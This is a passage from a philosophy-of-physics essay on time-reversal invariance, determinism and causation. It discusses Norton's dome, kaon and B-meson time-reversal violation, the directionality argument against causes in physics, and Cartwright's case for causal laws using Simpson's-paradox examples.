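In the reversed collision, the balls come in at 1 and −3 and go out at −3 and 1. They exchange velocities again, so Newton's laws permit this collision too.

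The reversed states have the same positions as the originals but opposite velocities. If we reversed only the order of the states and kept their velocities, A would start at −1 m with a velocity of −1 m/s, which points left, yet move right to reach 0 a second later. This would be a contradiction whatever the laws of motion were, because velocity is by definition the rate at which position changes.

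### Albert and the magnetic field

The philosopher David Albert accepts this much, but he thinks the state of a particle at an instant includes only its position, so we need only reverse the order of the positions, which also reverses the velocities. He disagrees with the textbooks about magnetism. To reverse a state in electromagnetic theory, physicists keep the electric field the same and reverse the magnetic field. Albert objects that magnetic fields are not the rates of change of anything, so a film run backwards would show them pointing the same way.

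Whether electromagnetism is time-reversal invariant depends on whether the magnetic field flips when time is reversed. One of Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, relates the electric field to how fast the magnetic field is changing. Reversing time changes the sign of that rate. If the magnetic field also flips, the two sign changes cancel and the equation still holds, but if it doesn't flip, the equation fails. Albert, who holds that the field doesn't flip, concludes that electromagnetic theory isn't time-reversal invariant, and that neither is quantum mechanics or any other serious candidate for a fundamental theory since Newton.

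Malament answers that the arrow we draw for a magnetic field represents a sense of rotation, like the arrow we draw along the axle of a spinning wheel. If we film a wheel turning clockwise and run the film backwards, it turns anticlockwise and its arrow flips. Struyve (2023), in *Time reversal invariance and ontology*, tries to deflate the dispute. Whether a theory passes Albert's test depends on what we take the world to contain, which the physics doesn't fully settle. Struyve argues that electromagnetism and quantum mechanics can pass if we choose suitably. Some other choices make even Newtonian mechanics fail, such as treating each particle's momentum as a property separate from its changing position.

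There may be no fact about which reversal is the proper one. Park (2026), in *Review of Bryan W. Roberts's Reversing the Arrow of Time*, calls time reversal "an oddball symmetry that lacks a canonical statement". Two-way determination doesn't have this problem, because its definition doesn't use reversed states. Maxwell's equations fix earlier fields as well as later ones whether or not Albert is right about flipping.

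### Decay

The two temporal properties can also come apart completely. Suppose the amount x of a drug in someone's blood obeys

dx/dt = −kx

where k is a positive constant. The solution is x(t) = x(0)e^(−kt), so the amount falls by the same proportion in every hour. Say it halves. If there are 8 mg at noon, there will be 4 mg at one o'clock and there were 16 mg at eleven, so the law fixes the past and the future alike. But the reversed history, in which the amount climbs from 4 to 8 to 16, breaks the law. (Farr and Reutlinger make the same point with a quantity that grows by one unit every second.)

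We can still make the decay law invariant by defining the "reverse" of an amount x as 1/x. The reversed history is then 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, which halves every hour as the law requires. Nobody would accept 1/16 mg as the reverse of 16 mg, and Farr and Reutlinger dismiss a similar trick for their example as unnatural. But the trick shows that invariance is easy to get if we may choose R freely, which is why Albert has a point when he asks for some independent reason to flip the magnetic field.

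The example also shows that two-way determination can have little practical use. The later amount fixes the earlier one, but nobody could work out the earlier amount from it in practice. After 20 hours the amount has halved 20 times, so calculating backwards multiplies any error in measuring what is left by about a million.

### Norton's dome

The philosopher John Norton devised a case that goes the other way. In Norton (2008), *The Dome*, a point-like mass sits at the top of a frictionless dome. The dome's surface drops by h = (2/3g)r^(3/2) at a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With this shape, the outward force on a unit mass is √r, and Newton's second law becomes

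d²r/dt² = √r

One solution is r = 0 for ever, in which the mass stays where it is. But for any time T there is another solution, in which the mass rests at the top until T and then slides off in some direction, with

r = (t − T)⁴/144

Six seconds after T, for example, r is 1296/144 = 9 and the acceleration is (t − T)²/12 = 3, which equals √r as required. Nothing disturbs the mass at T, and the theory gives no probabilities for when it will start moving. T is the last instant of rest, so there is no first instant of motion at which to look for a cause.

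This equation is time-reversal invariant because replacing t with −t leaves the second derivative unchanged and the force depends only on position. The reverse of a spontaneous launch is a mass that someone has flicked up the dome at exactly the right speed to stop at the top and stay there. Norton warns in an earlier web page, also called *The Dome*, that this works only for certain shapes. On a hemisphere, the mass would take forever to come to rest at the top, so there is no such motion to reverse.

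So the laws don't fix the future or the past of a mass at rest on top of the dome at noon, which may have always been there or may have slid up and stopped at eleven. If a time-reversal invariant law allows two histories to start in different states and reach the same one, it also allows their reverses, which share a state and then diverge. Such a law therefore can't fix the future in general without also fixing the past.

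Many people suspect that the dome is illegitimate, usually because its force, √r, violates the Lipschitz condition, which limits how sharply a force may change from place to place. The condition requires some number K such that the forces at any two nearby points never differ by more than K times the distance between them. On the dome, the force is zero at the top and 0.1 at a distance of 0.01 units, so the difference is 10 times the distance. At 0.0001 units the force is 0.01, or 100 times the distance, and the ratio grows without limit closer to the top, so no K is large enough. When a force satisfies the condition, a theorem guarantees that initial position and velocity fix a unique motion. Korolev argues that the condition belongs in Newtonian mechanics and that, without it, we shouldn't be surprised to get physically impossible solutions.

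Norton replies that the condition is sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary, so making it a law might rule out systems that nobody objects to. He also thinks that critics who look for a flaw in the dome are adding determinism to Newton's laws without saying so. Textbooks use table tops with sharp edges, which are less smooth than his dome.

A newer result suggests that the dome's indeterminism depends on treating the body as a point mass. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, replaced the point mass with a rigid sphere and proved that the sphere stays at the top, however small it is. The centre of the sphere follows a more gently rounded path than the surface, so the force along that path near the top grows only in proportion to distance. A body that starts exactly at rest would therefore need infinite time to leave.

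However, Norton and Malament, in *Norton's Slippery Slope*, both describe versions without a dome, in which a distant particle attracts the mass with a force chosen to give the same equation. Malament calls this force completely contrived. He answers "It depends" to the question of whether Newtonian mechanics is deterministic, because nobody has settled what counts as a Newtonian system. Fletcher (2011), in *What Counts as a Newtonian System?*, similarly finds several versions of classical mechanics, each useful for some purposes, and no reason to prefer one overall. That seems right, but the equation d²r/dt² = √r is still time-reversal invariant and still doesn't fix the future, whether or not it describes a Newtonian system.

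### Kaons and the CPT theorem

The actual laws of physics are not perfectly symmetric in time. An asymmetry can help explain the direction of causation only if it affects ordinary things like stones and windows, and only if it makes earlier states determine later ones in a way that later states don't determine earlier ones.

The best-established failure of time-reversal symmetry is in particle physics. The operation called C swaps particles with antiparticles, P swaps left with right as a mirror does, and T reverses time. According to the CPT theorem, any quantum field theory that meets some standard conditions is unchanged when we apply all three together. Experiments on short-lived particles called kaons show that the laws change when we apply C and P together. The laws must therefore change under T as well, because if T alone made no difference, the theorem would imply that C and P together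 made no difference either.

There is also more direct evidence of T violation. According to Discover's *Time-Reversal Violation Is Not the "Arrow of Time"*, physicists first looked for it in kaons, though there is some controversy over whether they measured it. The BaBar experiment then timed how B mesons, another kind of short-lived particle, change from one form into another, compared this with the exact reverse change, and found the violation. Ashtekar, in *Response to Bryan Roberts*, argues that such experiments can be interpreted without the details of quantum mechanics. Struyve accepts that no choice about what the world contains will restore the symmetry here, though such a choice might for electromagnetism.

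This violation still doesn't give causation its direction. Like the decay law, the laws in question lack time-reversal invariance but keep two-way determination, so we can still calculate an earlier quantum state from a later one. The violation also doesn't explain why broken windows stay broken. By the CPT theorem, the laws permit a mirror-image window of antimatter whose shards fly together and throw out a stone. Antimatter glass would differ from ordinary glass only through effects like those in kaons and B mesons, which have almost no bearing on how glass breaks.

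### Laws of chance

If the basic laws are probabilistic, they may themselves be asymmetric in time. In 1965 the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem that many philosophers have taken to show that no probabilistic law can be symmetric between past and future.

In a toy example, a box has a left and a right half and holds one particle. The law governing the particle gives it a 20% chance of switching sides in the next minute, whichever side it is on. If we prepare 100 such boxes with 90 of the particles on the left, then a minute later, on average, 18 particles will have crossed from left to right and 8 will have stayed on the right. So 18 of the 26 particles now on the right, or 69%, came from the left. Had we started with 50 on each side, the figure would have been 10 out of 50, or 20%. How we prepare the boxes therefore affects the probability that a particle now on the right came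 from the left, but not the probability that one on the left will cross to the right. Friederich and Tyagi (2026) derive this difference in general from Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing conditional probabilities, in *Can Quantum Field Theory be Recovered from Time-Symmetric Stochastic Mechanics?*

Could we simply make both chances a matter of law? Watanabe's theorem says that the two sets of chances together determine how often each starting state occurs. For events i at the earlier time and j at the later one,

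1/p(i) = Σⱼ p(j | i)/p(i | j)

If the chance of a switch is 20% in both directions, each term in the sum is 1 and p(i) is 1/2. The law would then require half of the particles to start on the left. But we can put 90 of them there, so it seems only the forward chances can be laws.

Di Biagio and Rovelli (2024), in *On the Time Orientation of Probabilistic Theories*, accept the theorem but reject the inference. Boxes left alone settle into an even split, and the theory's chances describe boxes that nobody has tampered with. Starting with more particles on the left biases the sample, so we should expect the backward chance to change. We can also bias the sample by selecting on where the particles end up. If we start with a large, evenly split collection, wait a minute, and keep a selection in which 90 of every 100 particles have ended up on the left, the backward chance of a switch is still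 20%, but 69% of the particles that started on the right have switched. Di Biagio, Donà and Rovelli (2020), in *The arrow of time in operational formulations of quantum theory*, argue similarly that the Born rule, which gives the probabilities in quantum mechanics, works equally well in both directions if we treat prediction and inference about the past the same way.

This reply seems convincing. It means that to conclude from the theorem that laws of chance point forwards, we have to add the premise that experimenters freely set how a process starts but not how it ends. That premise is true, but it is already about what people can and can't bring about. Di Biagio and Rovelli think it comes from the growth of entropy in our surroundings, not from the laws.

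### Friction and heat

Friction and heat flow look more promising, because they affect almost everything people do. A film of a puck slowing down on a rough table looks wrong in reverse, because the puck speeds up by itself.

Suppose friction slows the puck by 2 m/s every second until it stops. A puck that leaves the 0 m mark at 6 m/s travels for 3 seconds and stops at 9 m, so its initial position and velocity determine where it ends up. But if we find the puck at rest at 9 m, we can't tell where it started. It may have come from 0 m at 6 m/s or from 5 m at 4 m/s, or it may have been at rest there all along. Under this law, earlier states determine later ones, but later states don't determine earlier ones. Farr and Reutlinger say that a fundamental law of this kind would support a causal reading.

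Heat flow is lopsided in a similar way. The heat equation has the same form as the diffusion equation, which, as Friederich and Tyagi point out, gives sensible answers when we start from a sharp concentration and run it forwards, but not when we specify one as the final state. Heat flow smooths out fine variations in temperature very quickly. In the time it takes a broad pattern along a metal rod to fade to about a third of its strength, a pattern ten times finer fades by a factor of about 10⁴³. To recover the finer pattern, we would have to multiply whatever trace remains by that number, which would multiply every error too. Some final patterns, such as one with a perfectly sharp edge, could not have come from any earlier state, because even a moment of heat flow would have blurred the edge.

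These equations leave things out, though. The puck's energy has gone into jiggling molecules in the table, and they move differently depending on how fast the puck arrived. If we include every molecule in the state, the classical laws of motion fix the puck's past again. They also permit the reverse, in which the molecules happen to push together and set the puck moving. So friction is one-way only in a description that ignores the molecules, and we still have to explain why energy spreads out among them so much more often than it gathers. (The usual explanation appeals to the low entropy of the early universe.)

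Causation has a direction even in processes without friction or heating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what would happen if someone hit one of two colliding balls with a hammer at the moment of contact. Surely the blow would change where the balls go, not where they came from. But Newton's laws support counterfactuals in both directions, so they give no reason to hold the incoming velocities fixed rather than the outgoing ones when we work out the blow's effects.

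## The argument that symmetric laws leave no room for causes

If Newton's laws give no reason to say that the hammer changes where the balls go rather than where they came from, perhaps physics has no causes in it. Farr and Reutlinger call the reasoning behind this conclusion the directionality argument. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 are premises, and the other two follow from them:

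1. Causal relations are asymmetric in time, because effects never come before their causes.
2. The laws of our well-established physical theories have the same character in both directions of time.
3. Laws with the same character in both directions can't ground a relation that is asymmetric in time.
4. So the laws of physics can't ground causal relations.
5. What the laws can't ground has no legitimate place in physics.
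6. So causal relations have no legitimate place in physics.

Facts "ground" a relation when they make it hold, as the latitudes of Oslo and Rome ground the fact that Oslo is further north. To support premise 2, today's defenders of the argument cite Einstein's field equations for gravity and the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change. They don't rely on Newton's laws, which are only approximately true.

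### Causation without a direction

The philosopher Alyssa Ney proposed in 2009 that we give up Premise 1, even though it sounds like a truism. She accepts that the fundamental laws relate earlier and later states symmetrically, and concludes that physics has corrected our everyday idea of causation, much as astronomy corrected the idea that the sun goes round the earth.

Suppose faulty wiring on Monday leads to a house fire on Tuesday. If physical causation is symmetric, the state of the world on Tuesday is as much a cause of its state on Monday as the other way round. But a fire investigator wants to know what someone could have done to prevent the fire and who is to blame, and citing the ashes as a cause answers neither question. The Stanford Encyclopedia expresses doubt that a symmetric notion of causation could help us understand intervention, responsibility or explanation, and it isn't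 clear how such causation would differ from mere dependence.

Farr and Reutlinger suspect that Ney and her opponents disagree only about whether to use the word "causation" for two-way dependence. Both sides accept that the laws are symmetric and that the everyday notion of a cause is not. Farr and Reutlinger would keep the word for the one-way relation that biologists and economists study. Relabelling the two-way relation also wouldn't answer the hard question of how one-way relations arise in a world with two-way laws.

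*On Temporal and Causal Asymmetry* (2024), a doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, defends a compromise in which causation can run both ways among the smallest constituents of matter but has a real direction among larger things. It argues that we already call some two-way relationships causal. Two playing cards that lean against each other might be an example, since each holds the other up. But these seem to be two one-way influences, like those between price and demand in Pearl's market, because removing either card makes the other fall. The colliding balls are different, because catching a ball after the collision doesn't change how it came in.

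The thesis also draws on Ney's later argument about the mind. Many philosophers argue that the mind must be physical because every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. If microphysics contains no causes, that argument is in doubt. This gives those philosophers a reason to want microphysical causes to exist, but it isn't evidence that they do.

Another weakness of Premise 1 is that some causes seem to act at the same time as their effects. Weaver (2025) argues that forces instantly cause accelerations. If he is right, a law could be causal without making later states depend on earlier ones. This avoids an argument about time but brings back the problem with algebra, because f = ma doesn't mark the force as the cause.

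### Why reversible laws don't exclude causes

Premise 2 depends on what "the same character" means. Many writers take it to mean time-reversal invariance. Physicists have found from kaons and B mesons that the actual laws aren't strictly time-reversal invariant, but Farr and Reutlinger argue that the directionality argument would fail on this reading even if they were.

Time-reversal invariance implies that if a state S₂ may follow a state S₁, then S₁\* may follow S₂\*, where the star marks a state with its velocities reversed. This would conflict with causation only if it let us infer that when S₁ produces S₂, S₂ also produces S₁. It doesn't, because the reversed states are different from the originals. The two balls on the frictionless track, for example, never have the same pair of velocities in the reversed collision as in the original one. Someone who thinks that incoming motions cause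 outgoing ones can say so about both collisions without implying that any state causes its own cause.

Weaver makes a similar point about logic. If Ann is taller than Bob, then Bob isn't taller than Ann, but he might have been if they had grown differently. Likewise, the asymmetry of causation means that an effect doesn't cause its own cause. It doesn't rule out the same kind of event being a cause in some other process, such as the one we see when the film runs backwards.

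The argument would be stronger if a process and its reverse were one process under two descriptions. Hans Reichenbach held this view, and if he was right, it makes no sense to ask which end of the process contains the causes. The philosopher John Earman objected that physicists don't usually treat other symmetries this way. They generally regard a process and its mirror image as two possible processes, even when the laws permit both. Farr and Reutlinger don't try to settle this dispute, but they argue that invariance alone doesn't settle it, so anyone who relies on Reichenbach's view has to argue for it separately. In *Causation and Time Reversal*, Farr (2016) suggests that many people see a conflict here because they already understand time reversal in causal terms, as a process happening backwards.

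John Norton, who devised the dome, has tried to derive a contradiction. He imagines a universe that contains only two processes. In process A, a wave strikes insulating material and scatters. Process B is the exact reverse of A, so every property of A has a counterpart in B. If each state of A depends only on earlier states, then each state of B must depend only on later ones, so the principle that causes come first fails for B.

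Frisch, in *No Place for Causes?*, replies that this assumes what Norton set out to prove. A and B match in every property that the dynamical equations describe. Defenders of causes think that processes also have a causal direction, which the equations leave out, and that it runs from earlier to later in both A and B. If Norton had a separate argument that there is no such further property, he wouldn't need the imaginary universe. Frisch is right that there is no contradiction here, but it is awkward that nothing else in that universe would reveal which way the causes ran. Frisch himself thinks it more plausible to object that nothing justifies adding causes to symmetric laws than that the two are incompatible.

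### Two-way determination as a premise

Farr and Reutlinger think the argument is much stronger if "the same character" means two-way determination. On their definition, one state depends on another when the second state and the laws together entail the first. For the colliding balls, the incoming and outgoing velocities each entail the other, given the laws, so the dependence runs both ways between the same states, with no velocities reversed. Their revised argument is that causal laws would express one-way dependence, but the fundamental laws express only two-way dependence and are therefore not causal.

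The law of friction expresses one-way dependence only because it leaves out the molecules. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, the basic rules themselves work in one direction. The game is played on a grid of squares, each either occupied or empty, and the state of a square and its eight neighbours determines whether that square is occupied at the next step. A square with no more than one occupied neighbour will be empty. A grid with one occupied square and a grid with none therefore both become empty, so the earlier state can't be worked out from the later one. Farr and Reutlinger leave open whether the fundamental laws of our world are like this. The best-known candidates for such laws are versions of quantum mechanics in which a system's state sometimes "collapses" at random into one of several others.

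Weaver objects that their definition of dependence relies on entailment, which is a relation between statements, not between states of the world. Also, a state that is incompatible with the laws contradicts them, and a contradiction entails everything, so every state would depend on that state. Restricting the definition to states that occur would leave out laws about idealised objects, such as bodies subject to no force, not even from their own gravity. These problems look repairable if we apply the definition to statements that describe states, and consider every state the laws permit, whether or not it occurs.

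A more serious question is whether two-way determination excludes one-way causation. Frisch sees no reason why it should. A cause may bring about its effects even if we can work out the cause from a complete list of those effects. In Pearl's circuit, for example, any one of the three values fixes the other two, yet Y causes Z but not the reverse.

Farr and Reutlinger anticipate an objection like this. They answer that if the laws give sufficient conditions for earlier events as well as later ones, we have no reason to call those laws causal. They note that Pearl's equations count as causal only because modellers assume that each one expresses a one-way dependence. This is correct, but it limits what their argument can show. In the circuit, the direction comes from the wiring, which we can't infer from the solutions of the equations. If the universe resembles the circuit in this respect, we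 can't learn from its laws which way causation runs, but causation may still have a direction.

Premise 3 has a similar gap. Symmetric laws can't ground an asymmetric relation by themselves, but they might do so together with other facts. Weaver quotes Earman on an example from cosmology. Einstein's equations are time-reversal invariant, but among the standard models of an expanding universe, those in which the history before some moment mirrors the history after it have "measure zero", meaning roughly that they make up a negligible share of the total. Given such laws, Earman says, it would be surprising if our world weren't asymmetric. The example shows that we can't infer a symmetric world from symmetric laws, though it doesn't establish that there are causes, since an asymmetric history isn't necessarily a causal one.

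### Laws that produce the future

The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks that the laws have a direction which their equations don't display. He holds that the passage of time from past to future is a basic feature of the world, and that the fundamental laws produce later states from earlier ones. Reversible laws are compatible with this view. If two balls can collide in one way, they can also collide in the reversed way, but time passes in the same direction during both collisions. The view is also compatible with laws by which the present state determines the past as well as the future, because we can calculate the past from the present without the present having produced it.

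In *Causation, Counterfactuals, and the Third Factor*, Maudlin argues that we use laws to identify causes. Suppose that Newton's laws hold and that particles exert forces on each other only when they are less than an angstrom (a ten-billionth of a metre) apart. Particle P is at rest, and a little later it is moving. In between, only particle Q comes within an angstrom of P. We can be certain that the collision with Q caused P to move. We needn't know what would have happened without Q. For all we know, a machine would have fired another particle at P if Q had missed.

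This is a good objection to theories that define causes by what would have happened without them, but it doesn't show that the laws supply the direction. If we describe the same events from later to earlier, P is moving and then comes to rest, and by Newton's laws the encounter with Q accounts for that change just as well. We can infer from the laws that P's motion changed because of Q. We can conclude that the collision caused P's later motion, and not its earlier rest, only if we already assume that causes come before their effects.

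Maudlin also distinguishes a world whose history merely conforms to certain rules from one whose history the rules generate. He imagines a world like the Game of Life, except that someone has tossed a coin for each of the 512 possible patterns in a three-by-three block to decide whether it will leave the central square occupied. Two patterns that differ only in whether the bottom middle square is occupied might both lead to an occupied centre. When the pattern with the extra bit of matter occurs, perhaps that matter is not part of the cause, since removing it would have made no difference. But perhaps it is, since the rules in this world generally work on whole blocks, and the matter was part of the block. People can agree about what would have happened in each case and still disagree about the causes, and Maudlin thinks this is because they disagree about what the laws are.

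So the idea that laws generate events makes sense and might matter to questions about causes, but physics may not give us any reason to believe it. Farr and Reutlinger observe that Maudlin's main reason, that we experience the world as changing and time as passing, comes from outside physics. He also argues that production helps to explain why entropy increases, and they allow that this might count as a reason from physics.

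### What belongs to a physical theory

Premise 5 assumes that the content of physics is limited to its laws and whatever they can ground. Russell's remark that there is "merely a formula" suggests this, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen has defended a similar view. He says that the mathematical models physicists use contain nothing that represents one event causing another, so anyone who draws the distinction does so from outside the theory.

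Frisch replies that a bare formula doesn't represent mass or force either. Until someone explains what the letters stand for, F = ma could be about anything. Every physical theory therefore needs an interpretation as well as its equations, and he asks why the interpretation couldn't include the claim that forces cause accelerations. The mathematics allows this, because we can add a one-way relation between states to any model and stipulate that the relation stands for causation. Earman would allow only a "minimal interpretation", free of "philosophy-speak", but physicists use causal language too. Frisch quotes one textbook that calls causality a "physically well-founded assumption" and another that calls it the "most sacred tenet in all of physics".

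This shows that causes could be part of a physical theory, not that they should be. If we swapped the meanings of "mass" and "acceleration" in F = ma, we would soon make false predictions about what scales and stopwatches show. But if we swapped "cause" and "effect", every prediction we could calculate from the equation would stay the same. On Pearl's account, the second swap would change our predictions about interventions, such as clamping a body or stretching the spring that pulls it.

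The Stanford Encyclopedia offers a different reason to reject premise 5, which is that starting conditions can have general features that hold across a wide range of systems. People may want to limit physics to its laws because everything else looks like a one-off fact. For example, the law of elastic collisions belongs to physics, but the fact that a certain billiard ball was at rest on a certain spot does not. But if starting conditions differ from final ones in some regular way, that difference seems as much a part of physics as the laws are. Frisch bases his own case for causal reasoning on an asymmetry of this kind.

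### Causes beyond physics

The argument needs another principle to get from "the laws aren't causal" to "causation isn't fundamental", and its defenders often leave that principle unstated. Farr and Reutlinger call it the Fundamental Commitment Principle, according to which we may accept causal facts as fundamental if, and only if, the laws of fundamental physics explicitly state them. The principle concerns what we are entitled to believe. Under it, a world might contain basic causes that don't show up in its physics, but nobody in that world would have good reason to believe in them.

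Farr and Reutlinger don't try to prove the principle, but they cite an argument for it from Price and Weslake. The argument is against a view called hyperrealism, which holds that physics may be symmetric but reality has a further, causal aspect that isn't. Price and Weslake object that putting causes beyond physics threatens to make them unknowable and practically irrelevant.

Two imaginary worlds contain exactly the same physical events but differ in the direction of a hidden causal arrow. In one, the arrow runs from the throw of a stone to the breaking of a window, and in the other it runs the opposite way. Every photograph and memory is the same in both worlds, so nobody could find out which one they live in. The difference also wouldn't matter to someone deciding whether to throw a stone, because she only wants to know whether the window will break, and it breaks in both worlds.

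This seems a convincing objection to an arrow that makes no difference to any physical event. It also weakens Maudlin's appeal to experience. If the sense that time passes depends on what happens in our brains, we would have the same sense in a world where the same things happened but nothing produced anything. But the objection doesn't support the principle as it stands. If causes depended partly on general features of starting conditions, we could learn about them by ordinary observation, even though no law stated them. Price and Weslake's argument supports a weaker principle, that we should believe in fundamental causes only if something in physics as a whole gives us reason to.

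People who accept the stronger principle usually do so out of respect for science. Ross and Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of Cause*, defend a view of this kind, naturalism, which holds that claims about what the world is fundamentally like should come, as far as possible, from science and not from common sense. They find the same attitude in Russell, who scolded philosophers for taking their views on science from one another. But this respect for science makes it awkward to dismiss the textbooks that call causality a sacred tenet. Ross and Spurrett recognize this, and try to explain why scientists keep talking about causes rather than tell them to stop. A naturalist can still hold that such talk isn't about anything fundamental, but that requires an argument about what physicists use it for, and listing their equations isn't enough.

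### No causes, no basic causes, or no use for causes

Philosophers have drawn at least three conclusions from the directionality argument. Russell concluded in 1912 that there are no causes and that philosophers should drop the word. His conclusion follows from the absence of causes in the fundamental laws only if nothing is real unless it appears in fundamental physics, which would rule out hearts, prices and barometers as well. So the argument doesn't support Russell's conclusion, whether we take it to be about time-reversal invariance or two-way determination.

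Neo-Russellians conclude that causation isn't fundamental, but allow that it may be real or useful at a higher level. Weaver, who opposes the view, describes it as "all the rage" in the philosophy of physics. Time-reversal invariance doesn't support the view, because reversible laws are compatible with causes that always come first. Two-way determination does support it, provided that the fundamental laws have this property, which they might not if quantum states collapse, and that only the laws can reveal fundamental causes. Even then, the argument shows only that we have no good reason to believe in fundamental causes, and some might still exist. Farr and Reutlinger add that this conclusion doesn't undermine a biologist's study of causes. Neo-Russellians do have to explain where the direction of higher-level causes comes from, and one popular proposal adds the low entropy of the early universe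 to the symmetric laws.

The conclusion in step 6, that causal notions have no legitimate place in physics, is separate from the claim that causes aren't fundamental. Someone could believe in fundamental causes but think that physicists don't need to mention them, or deny that causes are fundamental but think that physicists need the notion of cause, as they need the notion of temperature. Step 6 doesn't follow on either reading of the argument, because it rests on premise 5, and physics includes more than its dynamical laws. Many theories that physicists use every day, such as those of friction and heat flow, aren't symmetric anyway.

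Frisch claims only that causal notions play an important role in some well-established theories. Ney (2016), in *Commentary for an Author-Meets-Critics Session on Causal Reasoning in Physics*, questions whether his examples reach fundamental physics, since several seem to involve approximations or special branches of physics. But she grants that, even if she is right, he has shown that causal reasoning is legitimate and common in physics today. Frisch and the neo-Russellians could therefore both be right, if physicists need causes in much of their work but the most basic laws contain none.

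## The argument that causal claims say more than physical laws

Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, based her defence of causes on practical questions that remain even if the basic laws of physics contain no causes, such as what people can do to avoid heart disease. She agreed with Russell that nobody can derive causal claims from the equations of physics, but concluded that there must be causal laws as well.

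She distinguishes two kinds of law. Laws of association state how often properties or quantities occur together. The association may be universal, as when a body of mass m under a force f has the acceleration f/m, or probabilistic, as in Mendel's laws of inheritance. Causal laws state what makes things happen, for example that smoking causes lung cancer or that perspiration attracts wood ticks. On Russell's view, every law is a law of association.

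### The life-insurance letter

TIAA, which insures college teachers, once wrote to Cartwright that its customers live longer on average than those of companies that insure the general public. The company added that it wouldn't be true to tell her, "if you own a TIAA life insurance policy you'll live longer." Presumably college teachers live longer than most people whoever insures them. Non-smokers also live longer than average, but giving up smoking does lengthen people's lives, so the fact about smoking is useful to someone who wants a longer life and the fact about TIAA isn't.

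Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some strategies are effective and others aren't, and which are effective is a matter of fact.
2. Laws of association don't distinguish effective strategies from ineffective ones.
3. Causal laws do, and nothing weaker would.
4. So there are causal laws as well as laws of association.

The first premise is hard to deny. In Cartwright's example, French canal builders in Central America discovered that spraying oil on swamps helps to stop malaria and that burying contaminated blankets doesn't. This was true whatever the builders believed about the disease, and however much the oil cost. Eagle (2023), in *Causal Fictionalism*, gives the example of the "cargo cults" of Melanesia. During the Second World War, islanders saw that clothing and medicine arrived where there were airstrips, so some of them built mock airstrips, and no cargo came. (Eagle warns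 that the real history is more complicated.)

### Smoking, exercise and heart disease

Perhaps an effective strategy is simply one that makes the goal more probable, in the sense that P(goal | strategy) is higher than P(goal). The TIAA policy already shows that this is wrong, since it passes the test and doesn't work. Cartwright also describes a case in which the test gets the direction of an effect backwards. Suppose that smoking causes heart disease, that exercise prevents it, and that smokers are much more likely to exercise. She gives no figures, but these invented ones fit her description:

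| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of heart disease among people who exercise | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Rate of heart disease among people who don't | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share who exercise | 80% | 20% |

Smoking is bad for people who exercise and for people who don't. But the overall rates are

Smokers: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16
Non-smokers: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.25

The smokers have healthier hearts because most of them exercise, and their hearts would be healthier still if they quit smoking. Someone who looked only at the two figures would wrongly conclude that taking up smoking protects the heart.

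To find out what smoking does, we have to adjust for exercise, just as the doctor had to adjust for patients' sex in judging the drug. Suppose there are equal numbers of smokers and non-smokers, so half of all people exercise. Suppose also that smoking doesn't affect how much people exercise, and that nothing else influences both smoking and heart disease. Then

If everyone smoked: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25
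If nobody smoked: 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.175

(It is a coincidence that 0.25 is also the present rate among non-smokers.) These are the results of Pearl's interventions do(smoke) and do(don't smoke), and his adjustment formula is the same calculation. Cartwright's own formula, published decades before Pearl's book, compares 0.25 with the present rate in the whole population, 0.205, and also implies that smoking is an effective way to get heart disease.

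She states the link between causal laws and probabilities as a general condition. C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation that holds E's other causes fixed:

P(E | C and Kⱼ) > P(E | Kⱼ) for every Kⱼ

Each Kⱼ is one combination of the other factors that cause or prevent E. If there are n such factors, each present or absent, there are 2ⁿ combinations. In the example, exercise is the only other factor, so there are two. The factors can't include anything that C produces on the way to E. Otherwise we would be splitting patients by their blood pressure after treatment, which would hide the benefit of a drug that works by lowering it.

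The condition also deals with a puzzle from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Someone picks either a piece of polonium or a piece of uranium at random and puts it in front of a Geiger counter. The chance of a large number of clicks is 0.9 with the polonium and 0.1 with the uranium, so it is 0.5 before we know which was picked. Learning that it was the uranium lowers the chance of many clicks, yet if many clicks follow, the uranium caused them. The chance drops only because the polonium is absent when the uranium is present. If we keep the polonium as it is, present or absent, adding uranium makes many clicks more likely. Cartwright says that every apparent counterexample she knows works this way.

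Requiring a cause to raise the probability of its effect in *every* such situation may be too strict. Swallowing an acid can kill, and so can swallowing an alkali, but swallowing both may do no harm. Cartwright answers that the cause of death is acid without alkali, or alkali without acid. She admits there is more to say about such interactions, but her argument about strategies doesn't depend on how they are handled, because a person choosing what to swallow needs to know about the combination either way.

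### Which differences to hold fixed

The word "cause" appears on both sides of Cartwright's condition, so the condition doesn't define causes in terms of probabilities. We can test whether smoking causes heart disease only if we already know what else causes it. A critic might hope to avoid this circularity by splitting the population in every possible way, without asking which factors are causes.

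She uses a real case to explain why that won't work. The graduate school at Berkeley was accused of discriminating against women because it rejected a larger share of them than of men. When three researchers looked at its 85 departments separately, the difference disappeared in most of them, and some departments admitted women at a higher rate. Women had tended to apply to the departments that rejected most applicants. This seems to clear the university, or at least its admissions committees. But if the difference had disappeared when the researchers split the applicants by how well they could roller skate, nobody would have accepted that as a defence, because we believe that applying to a crowded department causes rejection and that skating doesn't.

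One might reply that skating could make a difference only through a fluke in the data, not to the "true" probabilities. Cartwright answers that a misleading correlation can pass any statistical test and stay stable over time. But the reply is better than she allows, because if the causal Markov condition holds and we have already fixed every other cause of rejection, splitting the applicants further by an unrelated skill doesn't change their probability of rejection.

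But the reply fails for factors that are effects. Imagine a pill that everyone with heart disease takes and nobody else does. For smokers and non-smokers alike, the rate of heart disease is 100% among people who take the pill and zero among everyone else. Splitting the population by the pill therefore makes smoking look harmless, even though these probabilities are neither false nor accidental. To see the mistake, we have to know that heart disease leads people to take the pill and not the reverse.

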